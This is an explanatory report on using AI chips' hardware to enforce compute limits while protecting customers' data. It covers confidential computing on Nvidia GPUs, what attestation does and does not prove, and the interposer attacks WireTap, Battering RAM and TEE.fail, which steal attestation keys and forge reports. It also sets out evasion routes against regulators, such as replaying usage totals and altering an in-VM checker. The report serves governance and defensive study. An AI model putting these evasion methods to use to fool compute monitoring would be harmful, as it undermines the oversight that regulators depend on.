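# Restricting AI chips without exposing customers' workloads

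## What must a compute restriction protect, and from whom?

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, both for their own use and to rent out. Developers cannot build the largest models without these chips, and only a few firms can make them, so governments have begun to regulate AI through them. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report their largest training runs. These thresholds depend on honest reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on computing totals reported by the companies themselves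 and have no independent technical way to check them.

A restriction mechanism is hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or a protocol that limits the use of AI chips or checks compliance with a limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four families. Location checks establish roughly where a chip is. Licences let a chip work at full capacity only while it holds a valid digital permission. Cluster limits cap how many chips can work together over fast connections. Workload checks test claims about what the chips computed, such as how many operations a training run took. All four have to work inside machines that belong to somebody else and often hold a third party's data.

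### A cloud, a hospital, a developer and a regulator

A cloud company with 10,000 AI chips might rent a few to a hospital that analyses patient data and several thousand to a developer that trains and runs a model. The developer's most valuable property is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If the law forbids undeclared training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a regulator has to find out whether anyone is using the company's chips for one.

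If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, all 10,000 together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ and reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Half the chips would need two months. A breach would therefore occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while the hospital's job may occupy a dozen chips for an afternoon. This difference is the main reason to hope that a restriction could leave the hospital alone.

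The cloud company is the operator here, since it runs the chips and can physically reach them. The hospital and the developer are customers, and the regulator is the verifier. In other settings the verifier might be a chip maker, an auditor or the other side of a treaty. The mechanism must put certain things out of each party's reach.

| Party | Must be unable to read | Must be unable to alter | Must be unable to forge |
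|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the cloud company) | Patient records, model weights, customers' inputs and outputs | Customers' code and results; the chips' counters, rules and firmware | Licences, location reports, a chip's signed statements about itself |
| Customer (the hospital, the developer) | Other customers' data | The same counters, rules and firmware | Licences; claims about the size or kind of its own job |
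| Verifier (the regulator) | Anything beyond the facts agreed in advance | Customers' jobs; the rules themselves, outside an agreed procedure | Evidence of a breach that never happened |

The hospital doesn't object to the rule, because it will never train a model that large, but it wants nobody, including the regulator, to see a patient's record. The developer's position is harder, because a rival could learn something about its methods from even dull facts about a training run, such as its exact length. The regulator needs only a very short answer to its question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that keeps detailed records. Many devices could combine these records into a single claim that a model took fewer than some number of operations, without revealing the exact total.

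The verifier is an easy threat to overlook, since it usually writes the rules. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, a 1990s design from the US National Security Agency with a deliberate back door for government eavesdropping. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. They also worry that leaks from a monitoring system could speed up the race it was meant to slow, because developers would learn of each other's breakthroughs. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, add that hardware for monitoring the largest AI projects could also be used to surveil legitimate users of such hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for arms-control-style agreements, requires that confidential data never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form.

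### Why confidential computing does not settle the matter

The cloud industry already sells confidential computing, which is designed to keep operators out of their customers' work. It runs a job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose contents the rest of the machine's software cannot read or alter. The device also produces an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, firmware and settings that lets a remote customer check the device. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the aim as making it economically or logically unviable for a platform's owner or operator to access data during execution. It adds that states and some academic institutions may judge viability differently.

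This is close to what the hospital needs. It falls short for the regulator because the technology's designers assume that the cloud operator's own guards keep attackers away from the hardware. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation, treats the cloud's operating system and its hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) as hostile. But it puts probing and other physical attacks out of scope because they are "managed by the CSP's physical security controls" (CSP means cloud service provider). According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing under a microscope, from what their TEEs should withstand. The Consortium includes some basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the wires between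 components, but it too excludes long or invasive ones.

A hospital can accept that assumption because it chose the cloud company, has a contract with it and can leave. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in effect advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to find another provider or use their own hardware. A regulator can't choose a different company, because it has to check the one under suspicion, which also employs the guards.

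A second difference, which seems to matter just as much, is that the customer may want the protection to fail. In ordinary confidential computing the customer wants it to hold, since the secrets are its own. Under a restriction, a developer with an illegal training run would want the mechanism to fail and might pay the operator to help. Many large developers run their own data centres anyway, so the operator and the customer are the same company, and there may be nobody on site who is on the regulator's side. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different kind of threat model, in which the users of the chips could be the attackers.

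A cloud company that can inspect its customers' jobs might notice a suspicious training run and report it. Confidential computing can remove this check. Once the developer moves the job into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an honest operator can no longer see the code and data, though it can still see how many chips the job uses, for how long and with how much power.

Availability also means something different for a compute restriction. A TEE cannot stop an operator from cutting the power, and both MITRE and the Consortium put such attacks out of scope. A chip without power can't break a rule on training, but one whose reports no longer reach the regulator may still be in heavy use, so a restriction has to count missing reports as a failure. MITRE does this by having the checking software class a machine as untrusted when no signed update arrives within a set time. That is enough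 for a customer, who can stop sending data, but a regulator also needs some consequence that reaches the chip or its owner.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Nearly every mechanism relies on the same few tools from cryptography. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find two sets of data with the same string. Suppose the developer gives the regulator the hash of its training log today. If the regulator asks for the log next year, a doctored version would not match the hash. A hash used this way is called a commitment, because it fixes the data without revealing it. If the data is easy to guess, such as a "yes" or "no" answer, the regulator could hash each possibility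 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random number to the data before hashing it, and keeps that number secret too.

A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message. To stop an attacker from reusing an old signed report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, which the device includes in its signed answer.

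Licences and reports both rely on keys stored in the chip, but those keys need different protection. The regulator signs a licence with its private key, and the chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key. The chip needs no secret for this check, but nobody must be able to replace the stored public key, or the chip would accept counterfeit licences. The chip signs reports with its own private key, called an attestation key. This key must stay secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false reports on any computer, without the chip.

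A valid signature also shows only that the key's holder signed the message, not that the message is correct. If someone rewires the counter that feeds a chip's security module, the module will put a valid signature on a false count. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that secure cryptographic components are only as trustworthy as their inputs.

The root of trust is the small component that must be correct for every other check in the device to be reliable. It is typically a secret key and a little fixed code. In secure boot, the fixed code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware when the device starts, and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on. According to ANSSI, the result can be trusted only if every step checks the next one before running it. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as the reference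 case in the literature, has keys fused in at manufacture and boots only signed firmware.

Nothing on the chip checks the root, so everybody has to trust whoever made it. ANSSI lists the manufacturer and its suppliers among the possible attackers, since someone there could copy the keys. A hospital will probably accept that risk, but two rival states might not, and researchers disagree about what to do for them. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design of their sealed processor so that every side could audit it. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that auditing the design doesn't prove that the finished chip matches it. It cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip's chemical doping, which added no circuitry and left almost nothing for an electron microscope to find. It proposes giving up on chips that both sides trust and having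 each side's own devices check the other's. The objection to audits is strong where states with large intelligence services face each other, but much weaker for a domestic regulator that already buys from the same chip makers as the companies it regulates.

### What "tamper-proof" means

Writers use several similar terms for physical protection, and the differences in meaning are important. The definitions here follow O'Gara and colleagues, with a sealed metal case around the cloud's chips as the example.

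- **Tamper-evident:** the case does not keep anyone out, but an inspector can see quickly and cheaply that someone has been in.
- **Tamper-resistant:** opening the case unnoticed, or getting at the chip inside, costs more than some of the relevant attackers can pay, though not all of them.
- **Tamper-responding:** sensors detect the intrusion and trigger a reaction, such as erasing the keys or disabling the chip.
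- **Tamper-proof:** no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper successfully.

The same case can be tamper-proof against a cloud company's technicians but only tamper-resistant against a national laboratory, so "tamper-proof" means little without a named attacker. Tamper-evidence works only if an inspector comes to look and the owner cares what the inspector finds. A tamper-responding case reacts on the spot, without an inspector. Petrie and colleagues want their enclosure to respond by wiping the private key that signs the chip's claims, so that a device that has been broken into can no longer produce validly signed claims.

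### How much the attacker spends, and whether it minds being caught

The most widely used scale of attackers comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its attackers include anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, even an otherwise respectable company. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

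Suppose a cloud company's chips carry signed firmware that counts operations, inside a tamper-evident case. This is probably enough if the company is a listed firm that might underreport its usage but fears a scandal. Ansari notes that commercial attackers mostly look for weak firmware checks or disguise their jobs, and existing techniques can in principle fix the firmware weaknesses. If the cloud instead belongs to a state that has signed a treaty but secretly wants a forbidden model, the state can afford a laboratory to open the case. The arrangement then works only if inspectors visit and the state fears what they would report. If smugglers take the chips to a country that admits no inspectors, no inspector will see the broken seal. Only protections that work without inspection, such as key erasure or expiring licences, are still useful, and they must withstand a patient attacker with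 physical access to the chip. CNAS warns that makers do not typically design today's commercial versions of these features to resist a well-resourced attacker with such access.

The covert case is cheaper to defend than intuition suggests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) takes over the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: someone who will exploit any gap, but complies when monitoring makes detection likely. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* states the condition for deterrence. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

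*p* × *C* > *G*.

An open attacker can try as often as it likes and needs one success. A covert attacker has to stay hidden every time.

Random inspection is very likely to detect tampering with many chips, but unlikely to detect tampering with just one. If *k* of *N* chips bear signs of tampering and an inspector opens *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every one is about (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. Suppose the cloud must tamper with 5,000 of its 10,000 chips to hide a two-month training run. An inspector who opens only 20 chips will miss all the tampered ones about once in a million tries. If the cloud only needs to open one chip to copy its attestation key, the same 20 inspections have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it. The damage from a copied key depends on the verifier's records. If a register ties each key to one chip in one place, the cloud can use the copied key to lie about only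 that chip. Without such a register, a verifier that accepts any genuine key from anywhere could let the cloud use one copied key to fake attestations for every chip in the building.

Ansari uses a similar argument about scale to conclude that tamper-evidence is the right standard even against states. A state could probe or edit a single chip in a specialised laboratory, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips without leaving traces for inspectors, much as in nuclear verification. This is persuasive for chips under inspection, as long as no single secret unlocks many of them. The argument does not extend to every attacker with less money than a state. A seal deters a smuggling ring, for example, less than it deters a government. Ansari classifies attackers only by what they are (companies, well-resourced non-state groups, states), whereas the CNAS scale also takes into account what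 they fear. Attackers can also change level. A state that leaves a treaty can go from covert to open attacks in a day, on the same chips.

Two complications weaken deterrence even in the covert case, and the draft on mutually trusted chips acknowledges both. First, an attacker can rehearse in private on a copy of the equipment and strike only once the method works reliably. Second, a mismatched hash may result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so a caught cheater can blame a malfunction. If the regulator accepts every such excuse, *p* shrinks, but rejecting them all means accusing honest operators whose hardware is faulty. The draft proposes measuring the ordinary error rate beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly close investigations. Each would disclose somewhat more of what the chips were doing, so a hardware fault in somebody else's rack could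 bring an investigator closer to the hospital's patient records.

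## What does confidential computing guarantee on an AI chip?

A server for AI contains two kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system and prepares the data, and one or more AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the heavy arithmetic. Confidential computing began on CPUs, and Nvidia brought it to GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes this as the first commercial version for GPUs. For confidential computing, the GPU needs a CPU with its own protection, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and most of the difficulty lies in joining the two.

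### The hospital's job from start to finish

Suppose the hospital wants to run patient records through a model on one of the cloud company's H100s. The operator first switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. According to Nvidia, the GPU then runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, wipes its state and memory, and sets up a hardware firewall against the rest of the machine.

Next the operator starts a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and normally the hypervisor underneath can read all of its memory. When the virtual machine is confidential, the CPU encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets, and decrypts it only inside the CPU package. The CPU also hashes the virtual machine's software as it loads. These hashes, called measurements, will let the hospital check which software the operator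 started.

The GPU's driver, the software that controls it, runs inside the virtual machine. The driver and the GPU need to agree on an encryption key, even though the operator can watch and alter every message between them. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own secret number with a public number from the other to get the same key. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public numbers cannot work out the key.

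The virtual machine still has to verify that it is connected to a real H100, so it requests an attestation, a signed report from the GPU with measurements of its firmware and settings. The signature traces back to a secret key, different for every chip, that Nvidia burned into the chip's fuses at manufacture. A checking program confirms that Nvidia issued the chip's certificate and has not revoked it, then compares the measurements with reference values for good firmware. Nvidia runs an online service for these checks. Customers can also run them locally, but may then use an outdated list of revoked certificates.

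Much of the GPU's side of this process is undocumented, so Gu and colleagues had to infer it by intercepting exchanges between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with patents. According to the patents, one small security processor on the GPU performs the attestation, but according to an Nvidia talk, another does. The hospital need not care which is right, because both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip, but a government that distrusts the manufacturer probably would.

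The hospital has to check the CPU's attestation as well as the GPU's, because a genuine GPU attached to an altered virtual machine would still expose the records. If both pass, the hospital releases the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of Claude, explains how to send that key through an untrusted operator. The protected environment generates a new key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The hospital's key service uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key, so the operator can relay the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it.

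When the job starts, the driver places a separately encrypted copy of the data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message also carries an authentication tag and depends on a running counter, so a changed or replayed message fails to decrypt. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU's package because Nvidia considers the memory there safe from everyday physical tools. When the job ends, the GPU resets, wipes its memory again and destroys the session keys.

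### What an attestation proves

If nobody has extracted the signing keys, a valid pair of attestations proves that the CPU and GPU are genuine, which firmware they run, how they are configured (including whether confidential mode is on), and what software the virtual machine started with. These facts are useful to the hospital, but they don't include most of what a regulator wants to know.

An attestation doesn't show where the chip is. Nvidia's product page presents this as an advantage, since customers can verify a platform "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". A chip smuggled to another continent would produce the same valid report as before. The report doesn't include the owner's name either. Nvidia's certificate identifies the chip, but a regulator would need a separate register to find out who bought it.

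Attestation doesn't show how much the chip has computed either. The CPU measures the software at launch, and Nvidia's 2026 article *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A virtual machine that runs for an afternoon can therefore have the same attestation as one that runs for two months. Daily reports would confirm that the firmware hadn't changed, but they wouldn't show how much computation the chip had done.

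Determining whether the job is allowed is harder still. A measurement is a hash, so the regulator can recognise a program only if it already has a copy to compare. Even a known program may be able to run both allowed and forbidden jobs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that fetches the encrypted model after launch, so that one audited program can serve many models, but all of those models then share a measurement. Similarly, a training program that reads the size of its model from a file after launch would have the same measurement for a student's experiment and for an illegal run of 10²⁵ operations.

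Finally, each GPU's report covers only that GPU. Eight valid reports show that eight genuine GPUs exist, but the job may be sharing its work over a network with 500 other machines. Showing that the eight GPUs belong to the same machine is not easy either, because an attacker might relay a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. In the summary of a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list binding separate components into one trusted system among the challenges they have faced.

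The procedure is also voluntary, because the operator decides whether to turn confidential mode on. Once it is on, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" switch, but users can set it by hand instead of leaving it to the attestation software, according to the August release notes (Nvidia, 2025). This is harmless when the customer wants the protection, but a developer with an illegal training run would skip the check. A regulator would therefore need a rule, or a change in the firmware, under which a chip without a valid attestation does not work or counts as a violation.

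### One GPU, eight GPUs or a whole rack

The Nvidia H100 has three modes. In CC-Off, it works as an ordinary GPU. CC-On turns on every protection. CC-DevTools works like CC-On but weakens the protection so that programmers can measure their code and find out why it is slow.

Sources disagree about how many GPUs can take part in a confidential job, mainly because the number kept changing. In 2023, Nvidia's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* promised software for a single GPU first and for several later. On Hopper, support for several GPUs came as a separate mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight H100s or H200s and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. Google Cloud, an early adopter, had already announced H100 machines with this mode by June 2024, when *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security* (Young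 and Lugani, 2024) described them. Its confidential H100 machines were in preview that October. In the later general release, Nvidia extended attestation to the switches but left NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance, so somebody with physical access could read that traffic.

Two Nvidia documents from August 2025 contradict each other about the next generation, Blackwell. A white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists a mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but Nvidia's release notes allow only one B200 per virtual machine and describe this limit as temporary. The white paper seems to describe what the chips could do, and the release notes what the software supported at the time. The software has since added support for eight GPUs. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a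 user confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on a later driver, and by June 2026 outside researchers had measured such a machine.

Gu and colleagues also reported in 2026 that their eight-GPU H100 server did not support confidential jobs that span several GPUs. Their GPU firmware was older than the version Nvidia's August 2025 notes require for Protected PCIe, so the limitation was probably due more to their server than to the H100.

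| Platform | GPUs in one protected environment | NVLink traffic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, CC-On | 1 | None | Software available since 2023 (H100) |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Preview in 2024, general release since |
| B200 | 1, later up to 8 | Encrypted | One GPU in August 2025, eight by June 2026 |
| B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Supported in 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Announced January 2026, since in production |

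The last row covers a whole rack, with 72 GPUs of the new Rubin generation and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain. VentureBeat called it the first platform to offer confidential computing at this scale. A rack is still small compared with the training runs that regulators worry about. A run on 5,000 chips would fill about 70 such racks, or 625 machines with eight GPUs each, and data would have to pass between them. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list direct transfers between GPUs and the network as incompatible with confidential mode, so this data has to take a slower route through the CPU. Nertney and Gilson's summary mentions an Nvidia solution for confidential jobs across several machines but doesn't give its speed.

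### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows computation inside the GPU, since the chip still computes on unencrypted data. The delays arise when commands and data move in and out of the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. Telling the GPU to start one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds with the mode on and 3.5 with it off. A language model can need about 180 of these commands for each step of text generation. In a synthetic test that sent the commands one by one, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the software bundled them into a single command, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

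This explains why published figures differ so widely. In the table, the B300 result comes from Nvidia and all the others from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai. "Inference" means running a finished model.

| Model | Hardware | Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | One B200 | Inference, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | One B200 | Inference, adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
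| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | One B200 | Inference | 2–3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Four B200s | Inference | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s | Inference | About 3%, but 14% for short answers |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 system | Inference | 1–7.5% |
| Two in-house models, 41 and about 43 billion | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Nvidia advertises that chips running confidential computing keep up to 98 per cent of their unprotected speed. Its measurements show an average loss of about 4 per cent, which is still small.

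Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and encryption takes between 10 and 18 per cent of NVLink's capacity. If the same loss applied to the 29-day training run on 10,000 chips from the first section, the run would take 32 or 33 days. It could well take longer, since Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine and expect transfers between machines to be harder to protect without slowing them down. A regulator who made confidential mode compulsory would noticeably slow the developer's work but barely affect the hospital's.

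### The counters that a metering rule would want

GPUs contain performance counters, which record how many instructions of a certain type a program runs, how busy it keeps each part of the chip, and similar data. Programmers use them to speed up their code. A regulator could use them for metering, since a threshold of 10²⁵ operations refers to something close to a count of arithmetic instructions.

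On the H100, confidential mode switches all of these counters off. Nvidia treats them as a side channel because anyone who could read them in detail might infer what a job was doing. The two aims of this report conflict directly here, because the setting that best protects the customer's work also removes the most obvious way to measure it.

The conflict persists on newer chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur state the same policy for Hopper and Blackwell. When Asad and Grunseid tried Nvidia's profiling tool on the B200 in 2026, it started, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. The standard function for timing GPU work was also unreliable and could return negative durations. They regard this as a deliberate protection against timing leaks, but according to the August 2025 release notes, the timing function was unsupported and Nvidia might enable it later. Nvidia's product page for Rubin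 doesn't cover the counters, so it is unclear whether the policy continues on that chip.

CC-DevTools mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in this mode fails attestation. The hospital should then refuse to send its data, and a regulator has no more reason to trust the counter readings than the hospital has to trust the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid could still read some coarser information from the protected GPU: its internal clock, its power draw and the share of time it was busy. With the 120-billion-parameter model under the heaviest load they tried, the GPU drew 728 watts unprotected and 712 watts protected, and was busy 83 per cent of the time in both cases. Such figures show that a chip is working hard, but not how many operations it has performed.

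The conflict is probably narrower than it looks, because a metering rule needs much less data than a programmer does. A programmer wants thousands of readings a second, which could expose the structure of a model, but the regulator could manage with one total per day. Nvidia could in principle write firmware that keeps this total inside the GPU and signs it, while no other software can read the counters. This would reveal very little about the hospital's work. The developer might still object to revealing even a total, and everybody would have to trust Nvidia's closed-source firmware to count correctly.

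### Two secrets in one machine

So far the hospital has owned everything worth protecting. If it uses the developer's model, the machine holds both the hospital's patient records and the developer's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this situation confidential inference. The hospital wants to hide its inputs and the model's answers from the cloud company and the developer, and the developer wants to hide its weights from the cloud company and the hospital.

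The guide treats protecting the model's weights and protecting the customer's data as separate guarantees, and a service can offer either without the other. If the cloud company decrypts the hospital's request when it arrives and then passes it to a protected model, the weights are safe, but the cloud company has seen the patient's record. To protect the record too, the hospital's request has to stay encrypted until it is inside the TEE. The hospital also needs to know that the program inside uses the record only to run the model. If it cannot check this, it is relying on the developer's word.

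Protecting the weights depends mostly on who controls the decryption key. The easiest choice is a key service in the developer's account at the same cloud company, but an attacker who took over an administrator's login could change the access policy and have the weights decrypted. Running the key service on the developer's own machines avoids that risk but requires some difficult engineering. In the strictest arrangement, the key never leaves the TEE. The guide also recommends logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until somebody needs it.

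One program has to handle both secrets in readable form, so all three parties should be able to inspect its source code. Inspection alone is not enough, because whoever builds the program from that code could add a back door. The guide's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, a process that gives the same result no matter who carries it out. Each party builds the program itself and checks that the resulting hash matches the one in the attestation.

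In most of the guide, each owner wants its own secret protected. For models with dangerous capabilities, however, the guide considers keeping the weights out of reach of even the developer that trained them. The developer would either train the model inside a TEE or destroy every unprotected copy after training. This is much closer to a restriction mechanism, because the protection has to work against the secret's owner.

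### Checking jobs that the operator cannot inspect

Confidential computing also prevents an honest operator from inspecting a suspicious job, by design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that one of the basic properties of a TEE is that debugging and tracing do not work inside it, so nobody outside can follow the computation. Operators have their own reasons to want to know what they host. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* notes that they cannot fully trust customers' jobs to be free of malicious code.

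The problem will grow if confidential mode becomes normal for valuable models, as many people in the field want. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance among possible improvements in AI security.

Confidential computing also offers a way to check a job inside the protected hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), describes a trusted computer as one that can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. It can also keep the input secret and reveal only chosen results. For a compute rule, the program would be a checker that the regulator and the developer have both approved, the input would be the developer's job, and the output might be a single number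 or a yes-or-no answer.

The developer would start its virtual machine from an image that contains the checker, and the attestation would show the regulator that the approved version was present at launch. All work for the GPU would pass through the checker, which would add up the operations and sign the total with a key that exists only inside the TEE. The regulator would learn the total without the operator learning anything new. The checker could calculate the number of operations from the size of each piece of work it passed on, so Nvidia would not need to reopen the performance counters.

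The main weakness is that the customer controls what happens inside a confidential virtual machine. Ordinary attestation covers only the software at launch, so a developer with full administrator rights could change the checker afterward. To prevent this, the image would have to deny the developer those rights, or the checker would have to run in a separate protected environment that the job could not reach. Neither solution helps with machines that run no checker. The developer could report honestly on 2,000 chips and train illegally on another 3,000, so the regulator also needs a complete list of chips and a rule for those that send no report.

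The hospital worries instead about leaks, because the regulator's program would run in the one place where patient records are readable, and every extra program there could leak them. Open source code and a reproducible build would help, as would keeping the program's output very small. One yes or no a day is 365 bits a year, enough for about 46 letters of text, so even a malicious program could reveal very little through its answers. It could try to signal more by varying when it sends them, which is a reason to fix the time of each report in advance.

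## What is left of those guarantees when the attacker has the machine?

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its main memory, where protected data travels encrypted. The operator, or anyone it lets into the server room, can install one, but a remote attacker can't.

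| Attack | Products affected | Approximate cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The server's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the power to alter it |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory; Nvidia's confidential mode indirectly | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, secrets from AMD virtual machines, and a way to pass Nvidia's checks without protection |

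SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke SGX's attestation using an interposer that only listens to the encrypted traffic, SecurityWeek reported. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interferes with the traffic, so an attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or restore old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD had already released fixes for BadRAM, a related attack by the same team, but the team reported that Battering RAM defeats them, in a talk summarised in TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026). According to KU Leuven, someone with access to the motherboard, such as a data centre's maintenance staff, could carry out the attack without leaving any trace.

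*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended WireTap to the latest servers. Earlier research had put the cost of watching memory traffic at around $170,000, but the team did it for less than $1,000. They extracted the key of an Intel server whose status was "UpToDate", so a customer's ordinary checks would have found nothing wrong. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that AMD's attestation keys were extracted too, but the researchers' own account does not mention them.

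### Encryption that repeats itself

The memory encryption in these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Suppose the hospital's program keeps storing test results, either "positive" or "negative", at the same address. An observer sees only two patterns, and anyone who learns what one of them means can read every later result. Secret keys can leak in a similar way if a program repeatedly handles the same values while using the keys.

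The encryption also does not protect against replay. If an attacker replaces part of the memory with an older encrypted copy, the processor decrypts it without detecting that it is out of date. This is a particular problem for metering, because an operator might be able to reset a usage total to last month's value without being able to read it.

Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, defended against both problems. The encryption changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time. A tree of counters and check values let the processor detect any data that was old or altered, and the top of the tree stayed inside the processor, out of an attacker's reach.

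These defences slowed programs down more as memory grew. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. But the tree itself takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch its levels as well as the data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. The old design would have needed four more levels.

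Intel removed the tree instead. According to Intel's own comparison, the server version still protects secrecy and integrity and prevents replay against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, it offers no integrity or replay protection, and it keeps data secret only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who watches it change. A stolen memory module would therefore reveal little, but an interposer on a running server reveals much more. The change made sense for cloud customers, who feared hostile software most and needed far more than 512 megabytes, which is too little for any of the language models in the previous section.

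### What a stolen attestation key is worth

For the hospital, a stolen attestation key is a serious but limited problem. The thief still has to get the hospital to send its records to a machine without real protection, and can only read what the hospital sends.

A compute restriction is much more exposed to key theft, because the thief may be the company it is meant to restrict. Whoever holds the key can sign a statement that an approved program ran inside a genuine TEE, when a different program ran without protection. Keysight (2025) describes the forged reports from WireTap as indistinguishable from real ones.

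Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with GPU jobs. They combined their broken Intel attestation with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, which they presented as their own. This let them run two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's checks. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU, because customers rely on the CPU's attestation to show that the GPU belongs to the same protected system.

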